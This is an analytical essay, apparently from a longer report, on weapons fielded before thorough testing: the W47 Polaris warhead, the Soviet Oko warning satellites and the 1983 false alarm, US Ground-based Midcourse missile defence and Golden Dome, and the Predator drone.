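The warhead, called the W47, weighed about 330 kilograms and had a design yield of 600 kilotons, some 40 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its first stage, the "primary", was a small fission bomb that set off a larger thermonuclear stage. In the primary, conventional explosive had to squeeze a plutonium core evenly from all sides. A fire or a dropped missile might instead detonate the explosive at a single point. Engineers call a warhead "one-point safe" if such an accident cannot produce a significant nuclear explosion. The W47 was not one-point safe, and in a safety test just before testing stopped in 1958, it exploded with a force of about 100 tons of TNT.

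Later that year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear testing. According to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), Livermore still lacked a primary that was safe by design and could no longer run the tests needed to develop one. Its engineers added a mechanical safety device instead. They folded a wire containing boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons, inside the hollow core. With the wire in place, an accident could not start a large chain reaction. When the crew armed the warhead, a small motor would pull the wire out.

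This was a reasonable solution on the evidence available. Similar devices had worked in other warheads, and the designers had "every confidence" in this one. It also failed in the safer direction, since a stuck wire would produce a dud in wartime, which is much better than an accidental nuclear explosion in a port. But the designers had no evidence of how the mechanism would behave after several years in storage, where warheads spend nearly all their time.

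### How many warheads would have failed

Corrosion eventually jammed the mechanism. Technicians found the fault by sampling stored warheads, many of which could not complete the arming operation. Miller and colleagues conclude that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was rising with age, but they give no percentage. Later accounts put the share at 50 to 75 per cent and credit that range to John Harvey and Stefan Michalowski, who reviewed the safety of the later Trident missile's warheads in 1994. The more specific claim that 75 per cent of the higher-yield W47s were thought to be unusable in 1966 often appears without a source and deserves less weight.

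For a submarine with 16 missiles, this range means that four to eight warheads would have worked on average, even if every missile had flown perfectly. If failures were independent and 75 per cent of the warheads were duds, the chance that all 16 would fail was only about 1 per cent. The Soviet Union still had good reason to fear Polaris, because even four working warheads would have caused enormous destruction, but American war planners who assigned one warhead to each target would have missed most of their targets.

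The Navy had also fired a Polaris with a live warhead in May 1962. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, the submarine USS Ethan Allen launched a missile from the stockpile, and the warhead exploded about 1,000 miles away. The test showed that the whole system could work, from launch to explosion, but not how reliably, since a stockpile in which half the warheads were duds would pass a single test half the time. The warhead was at most about two years old, and technicians had modified it before the test, so it may not have represented the others.

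Livermore could not find a practical way to repair the mechanism, so it replaced the whole primary with one known to be one-point safe. Certifying the new design required another nuclear test. Miller and colleagues describe the repair without dating it. If the 1966 figure is right, the work was unfinished almost six years after the first patrol. The Navy kept versions of the W47 in service until 1974.

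### The schedule and the test ban

Both the rushed schedule and the testing moratorium contributed to the fault. Without the moratorium, Livermore could have kept testing in 1959 and might have produced a primary that needed no wire. If the Navy had not been under pressure to deploy in 1960, it could have waited until the United States resumed testing in September 1961, ten months after the first patrol. But nobody knew at the time when or whether testing would resume, so the Navy would have faced an open-ended delay, which is much harder to accept than one of ten months.

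The moratorium complicates the argument that rivalry reduces testing, because it was an act of restraint between rivals. It prevented the United States from gathering evidence about its weapons while the missile gap made the country unwilling to wait for that evidence. An agreement to slow down can therefore make weapons less reliable if it stops testing but not fielding.

Miller and colleagues had an interest in stressing the test ban, because they worked at Livermore and were answering members of Congress who had asked whether the United States could maintain its warheads without nuclear tests. Their own history shows that technicians found the jammed wires through inspection, without a nuclear explosion, so the moratorium did not hide the problem. It did prevent the development of a design that did not need the wires. The problem also took time to appear, and nobody can observe five years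 of corrosion in a programme that goes from development to deployment in three. Engineers can try to speed up ageing with heat or humidity, but they have to guess which chemical changes will matter.

Other warheads aged badly too. The W45, which Livermore developed partly during the moratorium, gave only half its expected yield when the laboratory later tested an aged one. Of ten designs that joined the stockpile between 1961 and 1964, half developed problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve, compared with three of the eleven that joined after 1970. The moratorium or the hurried years around it may have contributed to the difference, but the numbers are small and the newer warheads had had less time to decay.

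Critics of the laboratories argued that many of these problems came from fielding weapons without testing them thoroughly. Miller and colleagues reply that no nuclear weapon is ever "thoroughly tested". A typical design gets fewer than ten nuclear tests over its life, and experts have to judge the rest. By the formula used earlier for repeated trials, even ten tests without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 26 per cent. The reply is fair for nuclear explosions, but less so for the W47's wire, because technicians could check the arming mechanism on many warheads without exploding them.

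At about the same time, analysts found that earlier safety tests of the B28 bomb had not covered the worst case. Despite high international tension, the United States drastically slowed production and delivery and suspended some bomber missions in Europe. Data from an earlier test then allowed it to move production to a safer design. The B28 case suggests that the military would hold back a weapon when it knew about a danger, but the W47 had a device that appeared to have solved its safety problem.

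### How Oko watched for missiles

Radars around the edge of the Soviet Union could detect American missiles only after they rose above the horizon, which left Soviet leaders about 15 minutes to decide what to do. Satellites might extend this to 30 minutes by detecting the launches themselves, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

Oko, whose name is an old Russian word for "eye", detected the heat of a missile's engine with an infrared telescope. Its sensors could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface, so each satellite viewed the edge of the planet at a shallow angle, where a rising missile would appear against the blackness of space. The satellite sent its images to a control centre south-west of Moscow, where computers determined whether a bright spot was a launch and officers checked the result.

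*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that took it from about 600 to 39,700 kilometres above the Earth and back, twice a day. A satellite could watch the American missile fields for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. The designers planned for nine so that the system would keep running if one failed and several satellites could look at the same area together. They knew that sunlight, direct or reflected off clouds, could blind a satellite, but it was less likely to blind several at once.

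The satellites were unreliable from the start. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 satellites ended this way before the designers removed the charges in 1983.

In 1978 the Soviet military nevertheless accepted the system for limited combat service. No more than two satellites were working at any time that year, and they could not see the operational American missile bases from their orbits. Podvig thinks they were probably watching test launches from California, and that only the ground control centre really began operating in 1978. The military moved the satellites into position to watch the bases in 1981. By mid-1982 it had seven working satellites, enough for continuous coverage, with more than one watching for most of the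 day. It formally placed the system on combat duty that year.

The 1982 decision therefore followed a technical milestone, but two of the nine places were still empty, and the spacecraft and software problems continued. The Soviet Union launched two more satellites in the first nine months of 1983. One exploded after less than four months, and the other never reached its working orbit.

### The false alarm of September 1983

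Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers at the control centre indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards four more. The officer in charge was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whom David Hoffman interviewed for The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999). The warnings came so quickly that the system alerted the General Staff automatically, before Petrov could judge whether they were real. In less than five minutes he told his superiors that the alarm was false.

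Petrov was partly guessing that the alarm was false. His training had taught him to expect a massive attack, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. The ground radars showed nothing, although they could not yet have seen missiles that had just left the United States. He also knew that the satellite warning system had flaws.

The most likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculate that one satellite, Cosmos 1382, was almost exactly in line with the sun and a missile base in Montana when the alarm sounded. High clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The designers had chosen the shallow viewing angle partly to reduce interference from sunlight, but near the autumn equinox that angle could make the interference much worse. The software was supposed to filter out such reflections, and programmers rewrote it after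 the alarm. In 1984 the Soviet Union also stationed a satellite over the Atlantic, which gave it a view of the missile fields from a second angle.

Cosmos 1382 had reached orbit in June 1982, so it had been through only one earlier autumn. It may have been in the same alignment then but without the right clouds, or recorded a reflection too weak to set off an alarm. Thousands of hours of observation in other months would have revealed little about this problem. People who test machine learning systems face the same difficulty, though Oko's software was conventional and far simpler.

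Petrov was also an unusual operator. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was an engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's software and took regular shifts at the control centre to keep up with the system. This probably made him quicker to doubt it, but a warning system is not ready for service if it is safe only when one of its software engineers is on duty.

A mistake by Petrov would probably not have started a nuclear war by itself. At least three levels of command stood above his centre, and Soviet forces planned mainly to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, not on a warning alone. But the alarm could have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command, which, according to Chatham House, would have unlocked the chain of command so it was ready to pass on a launch order. Relations with the West were already very tense.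 Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and NATO was about to hold a nuclear exercise that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for a real attack.

### Did competition with the United States cause the haste?

The main evidence of haste is Petrov's statement to The Washington Post that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service and that it was "raw". Retellings make this evidence seem stronger than it is. Russia Matters also writes that Oko entered service before it was fully ready, but relies mainly on Hoffman's later book, *The Dead Hand*. Forden and colleagues mention the rush while describing Petrov's complaint about the official investigation. All three accounts may therefore rest largely on Petrov's testimony.

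He was well placed to describe the system because he had worked on it since the 1970s, but he also had a reason to stress its faults, since he believed that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat. There is good evidence elsewhere that the system was flawed. Podvig's account of the spacecraft failures and software problems draws on the memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces. These faults are not proof that anyone rushed the system, however, and Podvig's history records no order to bring the 1982 date forward.

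Rivalry had more to do with the decision to start the programme. *Early warning satellites in Russia* (2005) describes it as an attempt "to make up for lost time" against the United States, which had been developing such satellites for years. The first satellite was launched in 1972, but the system did not enter combat duty until 1982, mostly because the satellites kept failing. The Soviet Union also did not try to match everything the American satellites could do. It did not require Oko to detect submarine-launched missiles because it did not consider them a serious enough threat to its own missile force, and it needed to detect only a large attack, not every launch.

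Some retellings connect the haste to the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to deploy in West Germany. These missiles could have reached Soviet targets within minutes and certainly worried Soviet leaders, but Oko could not have helped much against them. It watched missile fields in the United States, and putting it into service sooner would not have let it detect launches from Europe.

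The most likely explanation is that fear of an American attack made early warning valuable enough for officials to be more willing to accept known faults. Domestic pressures may also have mattered. Petrov thought that officially rewarding him would have meant blaming others, probably including the influential scientists who had designed the system. With so much to lose, those scientists might also have resisted a delay, although these accounts include no document showing that they did. The accounts also mention no order to cut testing short because of American progress.

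American false alarms are a useful comparison because the United States had operated infrared warning satellites for about a decade by 1980. On 3 June that year, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A command aircraft took off in the Pacific before officers ended the alert, about half an hour after it began. A faulty 47-cent computer chip had caused the false alarm. The same error returned three days later while technicians were trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

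So a false alarm does not prove that a country fielded its warning system too early. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) adds that American officers gave great weight to the faulty display even though they could see data directly from satellites and radars that showed no attack. They were following checklists that assumed the Soviet Union might attack at any moment. Petrov avoided giving Oko's false alarm too much weight because he distrusted the system. If an AI system had produced the American display, the officers might have found it even harder to reject, since calling headquarters would not help if nobody there understood how the system had reached its conclusion.

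### Failures that harm the owner and failures that harm both sides

A W47 that failed to explode would have harmed the United States and spared the Soviet Union, while a false alarm from Oko that led to war would have devastated both countries. Oko could also have failed in a way that hurt one side and helped the other. If it had missed a real attack, the Soviet Union would have lost its extra warning time and the United States would have gained surprise. Making the software more sensitive reduces the chance of missing an attack but makes false alarms more likely. A country that worries only about its own weakness will therefore tend to make the system too sensitive, which endangers everyone.

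| Outcome | Effect on the owner | Effect on the rival | Owner's relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead fails to explode in war | Misses a target | Is spared a strike | Worse |
| Satellites miss a real attack | Loses warning time | Gains surprise | Worse |
| Satellites correctly report an attack | Gains time to respond | Loses surprise | Better |
| False alarm leads to nuclear war | Devastated | Devastated | Little changed |

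An accurate measure of relative advantage would reflect the W47's fault. Suppose that a navy has 160 missiles and its rival has 60, and that all of the rival's missiles work. The navy seems to be ahead by 100, but if 75 per cent of its warheads are duds, it has only 40 working missiles and is behind by 20. A commander who wants to stay ahead therefore has good reason to find the duds, as Horowitz's argument about reliability would predict. But counting missiles does not reveal duds, and Americans had discussed the missile gap in terms of missile counts. The Soviet Union could not see the fault either. Until a war began, a dud that it believed would work deterred it as well as a working warhead did.

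Even a perfect measure of relative advantage would give little weight to the danger of a false alarm. It would count 15 extra minutes of warning as a Soviet gain, but if war destroyed both countries equally, their losses would cancel out. The same cancellation made racing attractive in the 2025 model of a catastrophe shared by both states. Any sane government also cares about its absolute safety, so the fear of destruction gives it a strong reason to prevent false alarms that the wish to be ahead does not.

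The risk of a false warning also gives each side an interest in how well the other tests its systems. In November 1979 an exercise tape on an American warning computer produced a false report of a Soviet attack, and the Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such errors, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. The two countries later exchanged some data on nuclear safety and testing. Moscow would have had no such reason to complain about the W47, since each dud warhead on an American submarine slightly reduced the threat to the Soviet Union.

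## US missile defence: deployed in 2004, tested afterwards

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD) is meant to protect the United States from a small attack with long-range missiles. In 2004 the Pentagon began installing its interceptors in silos in Alaska and California, before anyone had flight-tested the version being deployed. GMD's stated opponent was North Korea, a far weaker state than the Soviet Union had been. The case therefore helps show whether a military will deploy a system before testing it only when it faces a close rival.

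### The decision of December 2002

Congress had made missile defence national policy in July 1999, with a law calling for an effective system "as soon as is technologically possible". George W. Bush gave it high priority when he became president in 2001. He withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that tightly restricted such defences. On 16 December 2002, five days after GMD failed an intercept test, he ordered the Pentagon to begin deployment in 2004.

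The order, the White House's *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2002), names North Korea as a state building long-range missiles to coerce the United States. Its reasoning is that a hostile government able to threaten a few American cities could keep the United States from defending its friends.

Before the order, the Pentagon was already building a test site at Fort Greely, Alaska, that could also be used in an emergency, and Congress had paid for five interceptors there. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, told senators in April 2003 that the order had "quickened the pace" without changing the direction (Kadish, 2003, *The Warfighting Community Has Been Heavily Involved From The Beginning*). He now planned up to 10 interceptors by the end of September 2004 and 20 by the end of 2005, at an extra cost of $1.5 billion for the whole missile defence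 programme.

### Capability-based acquisition

A military buying a weapon normally starts with requirements, such as how many incoming missiles the weapon must stop and how often. In January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld adopted a capability-based approach for missile defence, under which the agency would instead build what current technology allowed, field it, and improve it in two-year "blocks". Kadish described this as "put capability into the field, test it, use it, get comfortable with it". He feared that traditional acquisition could take up to 20 years, by which time the threat and the technology would have changed.

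Rumsfeld also exempted the agency from several ordinary rules. According to Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002), it no longer had to report on costs and schedules or follow the regulations that make commanders spell out requirements, and the Pentagon's test office would not oversee many of its test programmes.

The agency also classed the whole system as research and development. When GAO recommended independent operational testing of each block, the Pentagon refused. It said that no law required such tests for items still in development and that it would conduct them before full-rate production (GAO's *Missile Defense*, 2004). A system that stays in development can therefore be deployed for years without a legal requirement for operational testing.

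Without fixed requirements, testers also have less to check a system against. Between two annual budgets, the agency raised the cost of its first block from $6.24 billion to $7.36 billion and cut the planned number of ship-based interceptors from 20 to 9. It set goals for the probability of a successful intercept, but did not explain what kind of decoys, or how many, it had assumed. Flexible goals are sensible in research because they let engineers respond to what they learn, but they also let an agency lower its target after missing it.

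In early 2003 Senator Carl Levin objected to a budget clause that he said would exempt GMD from operational testing. Officials denied that this was its purpose, and Kadish offered to change it. Rumsfeld had defended deploying first at a hearing in February, where he rejected waiting to have "every 'i' dotted and every 't' crossed", according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

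Rumsfeld and Kadish argued that the Pentagon had to field equipment to test it realistically. This was true of the radars and communications, which stretched across several time zones. It was less convincing for the interceptors because, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, the Pentagon had no plans to launch any from Fort Greely in tests.

### What a kill vehicle has to do

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system is designed to hit a warhead while it coasts through space. Satellites detect the launch, radars track the missile, and computers on the ground work out where an interceptor could meet it. A rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space and releases it. The kill vehicle receives updates from the ground, finds the target with an infrared sensor and steers into its path with small thrusters. It carries no explosive, because a collision at several kilometres per second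 is enough to destroy a warhead.

The lack of air in space helps the attacker. In the atmosphere a balloon soon falls behind a heavy warhead, but in space the two travel together. A missile can release balloons alongside its warhead, and the kill vehicle has to tell them apart by appearance and temperature. The attacker can heat the balloons to resemble a warhead, or hide the warhead inside one.

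The tests before Bush's order avoided much of this difficulty. Engineers gave the kill vehicle information about the target in advance and calculated the first intercept plan by tracking a beacon on the target, as Boese reports in *Pentagon, Levin Dispute Missile Defense Success, Testing*. Kadish called the tests "very scripted". They also repeated the same flight geometry, which he blamed on the treaty and the limits of the test range. They used a substitute booster rocket because the real one was not ready.

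Scripted tests are normal early in development. If a kill vehicle can't hit a target even with advance information about it, engineers learn nothing more by disguising the target. Five hits in eight attempts were good evidence that the basic method of steering into a warhead worked, but much weaker evidence that the system could stop an attack in which the enemy chose the decoys. Kadish said the software could distinguish warheads from "basic decoys and debris", but an enemy could use more sophisticated decoys.

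In March 2003 Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told senators that GMD would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping a North Korean missile. Senator Levin replied that he knew the classified figure and was surprised by Aldridge's claim. Two days later Aldridge explained that he meant the chance of stopping a single missile with several interceptors.

Five hits in eight tests suggest that one interceptor works 62.5 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, three interceptors would then have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.375³) of hitting the missile at least once. But eight tests are very few, and a true hit rate of only 29 per cent would produce five or more hits about one time in twenty. At that rate, the United States would need seven interceptors for a 90 per cent chance of a hit. GAO expected only five to be in place by September 2004.

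The failures might not be independent either. Extra interceptors protect against a random fault, such as a bad valve, but a decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool the next, because its sensor and software are similar. Decoys also use up interceptors. GMD had 44 in 2021, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. If the military fired four at every object it could not rule out, one missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing balloons would use all 44.

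### The test record

After the eighth test, two years passed without another intercept attempt. Late deliveries of the interceptor delayed the tests by at least ten months, but the deployment date did not change. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2004), which campaigned against early deployment, reported that four of the six intercept tests due by October 2004 had been cancelled. The agency attributed the cancellations to a shortage of missiles and other factors.

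By the end of 2004, the United States had eight interceptors in the ground and had declared an initial capability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense*. Interceptors failed to launch in tests that December and again in February 2005. The table draws on the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) and adds a test from December 2023.

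| Period | Attempts | Hits | Conditions and causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 8 | 5 | Scripted tests with a substitute booster. One sensor's cooling failed, and two kill vehicles did not separate from their boosters |
| December 2004 to February 2005 | 2 | 0 | Neither interceptor launched, one because of a software setting and the other because a silo arm did not retract |
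| September 2006 to December 2008 | 3 | 3 | The 2006 hit was a glancing blow. Another test in 2007 did not count because the target malfunctioned |
| January 2010 to July 2013 | 3 | 0 | Problems with the kill vehicle and a sensor, a guidance error in the final seconds, and a kill vehicle that did not separate |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 | First target of intercontinental range in 2017, first use of two interceptors against one target in 2019, and an intermediate-range target with countermeasures in 2023 |

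This makes 12 hits in 20 tests, though other totals differ slightly. The agency had already counted 12 successes in 19 attempts before the 2023 test, probably because it counted both 2019 interceptors as hits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* excludes the glancing blow of 2006, which Michael Gilmore, a later head of DOT&E, scored as "a hit, but not a kill". On any count, the system had no successful intercepts between October 2002 and September 2006, a period that includes its entire first deployment.

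In three of the eight failures, the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. Kadish blamed the December 2002 failure on poor quality control and promised to prevent a repeat, but the same kind of failure occurred in July 2013 with a different booster. The four most recent tests all succeeded, which is progress, but even a system that failed 40 per cent of the time would have about a 13 per cent chance of passing four tests in a row.

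### Repairing interceptors already in their silos

To meet the 2004 deadline, the agency developed, tested and built the interceptors at the same time. This was an extreme case of concurrency, the practice of producing or deploying a weapon while still developing it. According to a GAO report quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2006), the agency's auditors found that design requirements were "unclear and sometimes incomplete" and that engineers had controlled design changes poorly. The auditors could not be sure how reliable the fielded interceptors were or how long they would last.

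In fiscal 2005 the contractors for seven parts of the missile defence system overspent by about $458 million, or 14 per cent, mostly on GMD (GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, 2006). The Missile Defense Agency had begun to improve quality control, but GAO warned that the pressure to field something every two years remained. The agency later had to begin an extensive programme to retrofit and refurbish the first type of kill vehicle, according to a GAO passage reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

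A second type of kill vehicle also had faults. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, DOT&E's report for fiscal 2012 found that GMD's capability had not increased because the programme was still correcting these faults. That year, a National Research Council committee concluded that the system lacked features long known to matter for intercepting warheads in space. It recommended a new interceptor and more radars.

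DOT&E has since judged GMD more favourably, though its wording has sometimes gone beyond what the tests showed. Its 2013 report credited GMD with a "demonstrated" partial capability against simple intercontinental missiles. Mostly Missile Defense's *The FY 2013 DOT&E Report and the GMD System* (2014) objected that "demonstrated" normally means success in an intercept test in missile defence. GMD first faced a target of that range in 2017. Before then, DOT&E had also warned of low reliability and new kinds of failure in tests, according to the military blog Alert 5.

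The office raised its assessment after the 2017 test. DOT&E's *Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* credits GMD with the ability to defend the country from a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, if the full network of sensors and command systems supports it. This ability is limited but useful, and the United States got good evidence of it about 13 years after the first deployment.

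The agency's attempts to replace the kill vehicle ran into similar trouble. It cancelled the Redesigned Kill Vehicle after the cost more than tripled and specialists repeatedly warned of technical problems (Defense Daily, *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*). In 2024 it chose Lockheed Martin to build a completely new interceptor (Judson, *Lockheed chosen to build new homeland missile defense interceptor*, 2024). That June, Defense Daily reported GAO's concern that the programme would again overlap design with production (*GAO Says NGI Plan With Overlapping Design And Production Adds Risk*, 2024).

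The new interceptor passed two tests in 2026 after motor problems caused an 18-month delay (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). Live tests are rare, so the programme has to rely on simulations, which remain a weakness. DOT&E warned in 2025 that the agency's models were not keeping pace with missiles, electronic warfare and countermeasures (Sherman, 2025, *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap*).

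### The case for an unproven defence

Kadish expected the first interceptors to have "limitations" and "gaps", and never told senators that they would be good enough for the long term. He argued that some protection was better than none. Israel had declared its first Arrow missile defence battery operational in October 2000 after only four successful intercept tests, then kept improving it. The United States had also deployed its first reconnaissance satellites and ballistic missiles despite test failures.

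His argument is stronger for GMD than it would be for most weapons, because GMD replaced no existing system. In the earlier worked example, fielding a system that failed left the military worse off than keeping its old equipment. If a GMD interceptor missed, the warhead would land where it would have landed anyway, so even a small chance of success could justify firing one. The Arrow comparison is weaker because Iraq had fired missiles at Israel in 1991, while North Korea had not yet flight-tested a missile of intercontinental range when Bush gave his order.

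Defenders also argue that an unproven system can deter. Bush's directive aimed at "undermining the confidence of our adversaries" that they could blackmail the United States with missiles. GMD can deter an attacker that simply isn't sure its missiles will get through, because a government with one or two missiles risks retaliation for an attack that may achieve nothing. The dud warheads on Polaris submarines deterred the Soviet Union in a similar way, although their faults were secret and GMD's test failures are public.

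The argument weakens as the attacker's arsenal grows. If GMD stopped each missile 90 per cent of the time, a single missile would get through 10 per cent of the time, but at least one of five would get through 41 per cent of the time. If it stopped each missile 50 per cent of the time, at least one of five would get through 97 per cent of the time. An attacker who wants to threaten a city needs only one missile to arrive, and may be able to add missiles or decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors.

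An untested defence can also lead its owner to misjudge risk. Suppose a president will protect an ally only if the risk of losing an American city is below 5 per cent, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy will fire a missile. With a defence that works 90 per cent of the time, the risk is 2 per cent and the president goes ahead. If the defence really works half the time, the risk is 10 per cent. Bluffing about a defence to deter an enemy is useful only if the president knows how well the defence really works, and Aldridge's estimate could have left a president badly misinformed. About two years later, the agency's director put the chance of a hit only at "better than zero", according to SpaceNews.

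### Was overmatch the motive?

Bush's directive fits the definition of overmatch quite well, since it aimed to stop an adversary from using its missiles effectively. But the fear of losing a city made officials willing to accept a weak defence quickly, and that fear would have existed without any doctrine of relative advantage. The United States was already far stronger than North Korea and had no reason to fear falling behind.

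Some evidence supports a broader motive. In September 2001 Rumsfeld included China in a list of missile threats when he asked members of Congress to fund missile defence, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). But ten or twenty interceptors could have done little against a Chinese attack, and the directive does not mention China.

The North Korean threat explains the choice of system better than it explains the deployment date. The directive gives no estimate of when North Korea might have a missile that could reach the United States, and the country did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017. Officials could not have known that in 2002, and a North Korean rocket had flown over Japan in 1998, so preparing early was reasonable. But the existing plan for a test site with five usable interceptors already offered protection against a surprise, and in April 2004 GAO expected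 the accelerated programme to have the same number in place by the deadline.

Bush presented the deployment as part of a commitment he had made on coming to office (Bush, 2002, *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative*). His deadline of 30 September 2004 fell about five weeks before he stood for re-election, but it was also the last day of the government's fiscal year, so the election may not have influenced the choice of day. Still, the clearest pressure on testing came from that deadline. When the interceptors arrived late, the agency postponed or cancelled tests and kept the deadline. No comparable evidence connects those cuts in testing to a North Korean advance.

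### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump returned to a much broader goal in January 2025, when he ordered a defence against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The programme, now called Golden Dome, would add layers on land and in space to GMD. A witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the current single layer was losing effectiveness against more advanced threats. Collins, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, told the House that the agency leads engineering, integration and testing for the new system, but a separate Golden Dome office runs the programme.

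General Michael Guetlein, who heads that office, plans a first stage by 2028 that links existing systems to defend against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on national leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A second stage, with newer technology, would follow by 2035. He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which the Pentagon has refused to brief on the design, estimates that a defence that fully carried out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

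Like GMD, Golden Dome has a deadline: 2028, the last full year of Trump's term. But it is buying one of its riskiest parts, interceptors that would orbit the Earth, more cautiously. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of these interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. The Space Force pays prizes for reaching each of four milestones and would award the larger production contracts only afterwards, if Guetlein's office considers the weapons feasible. So far, Golden Dome, which is meant to defend against Russia and China, requires more proof before producing its new interceptors than Bush required for a defence against North Korea, but the programme has not yet had to choose between that caution and its 2028 deadline.

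## Two counterexamples: the Predator drone and the Sergeant York gun

Like the Polaris warheads, the Soviet warning satellites and the first GMD interceptors, the Predator drone entered service with serious faults, but American commanders found it useful enough to keep asking for more. The US Army ordered 146 Sergeant York anti-aircraft guns before testing the weapon under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1985 after a test against simulated Soviet helicopters.

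### Predator prototypes in the Balkans

The Predator is a slow propeller aircraft that a crew on the ground flies by remote control while its cameras send back live video. It followed a long run of failures. Between the end of the Vietnam War and 1999, the Pentagon cancelled at least nine drone programmes after spending $4 billion on them, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1999). The Army's Aquila alone cost about $1 billion. The Pentagon committed itself to Aquila in 1979, when several of the main parts did not exist, including a data link that could resist jamming, and the Army gave up on it eight years later.

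The Pentagon developed the Predator through an Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, a kind of programme it began in 1994. In these programmes, engineers built a few prototypes from technology that already worked, military users tested them, and officials then decided whether to buy. The Predator's designers started from the Gnat 750, a drone developed earlier for the CIA. The Pentagon ordered ten aircraft in January 1994, and prototypes flew over Bosnia in 1995 and 1996. They reached the Balkans within 19 months, while a new system normally took 11 years to field (DVIDS's *Predator Demonstrates Worth Over Kosovo*).

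The Predator's deployment to Bosnia also served as a test. Operators found that the cameras could not see through cloud and that ice formed on the wings, so the manufacturer added an imaging radar and a de-icing system. The Pentagon did not formally commit to buying Predators until 1997. GAO contrasts this with Hunter, another drone, which went into production in 1993. Its manufacturer was already building seven systems, at a cost of $171 million, when tests revealed serious problems with the engines and software.

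A promising invention and a war in which to try it were enough to get the Predator into the field early, without pressure from a close rival. *Assessment of Accelerated Acquisition of Defense Programs* (Van Atta, Kneece and Lippitz, 2016) classes it as an experiment with an immature technology for which the military had not yet written a formal requirement.

### What testers found in Nevada

In October 2000, Air Force testers took four Predators, a ground station and 58 people to a desert airfield in Nevada, where they tried to keep watch over a mock battlefield for a week. DOT&E's *FY 2001 Annual Report* (2002) concludes from the results that the Predator was neither operationally effective nor suitable.

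The Air Force wanted a Predator over a target 400 nautical miles away at least 75 per cent of the time. DOT&E estimated that the system could achieve 60 per cent, and only with a procedure for handovers between aircraft that a commander restricted soon after the test. Errors in locating targets were about twice the permitted size. The radio link through the aircraft was unreliable. Each aircraft needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, but continuous coverage required flights of at least 20 hours.

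Weather made the test harder to interpret. The Air Force had barred the new de-icing wings after engineers found a flight profile that was unsafe with them. Bad weather then grounded the drones three times, and the testers lost access to the range for another day, so they flew little more than half the planned hours. DOT&E still considered the test adequate to support its conclusions.

The Air Force's own testers saw the same problems and called the Predator "effective, but not without limitations and difficulties". They and DOT&E mainly disagreed about how much the problems mattered. DOT&E gave more weight to the missions in the Air Force's requirements document. It explained that the aircraft looked better in the field because commanders gave it only tasks it could manage and operators had found ways around many of its faults. One Air Force general who had read DOT&E's findings said the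 Predator was "working well with us" (*The Little Predator That Could*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002).

Commanders were probably comparing the Predator with what they had before. Satellites and U-2 spy planes often gave them pictures that were days old, so live video was a great improvement even if it came only in good weather. DOT&E has made such comparisons too. For the F-22 fighter, it described a plan to measure how well the new aircraft escorted attack planes compared with the older F-15. The Nevada test did not measure how commanders would have managed without the Predator.

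### What the losses cost

The Predator later flew over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. During a B-52 raid in Kosovo in 1999, staff officers at an operations centre could watch the bombs strike on the drone's video. Two years later in Afghanistan, AC-130 gunship crews received the video directly and could study a target before they reached it.

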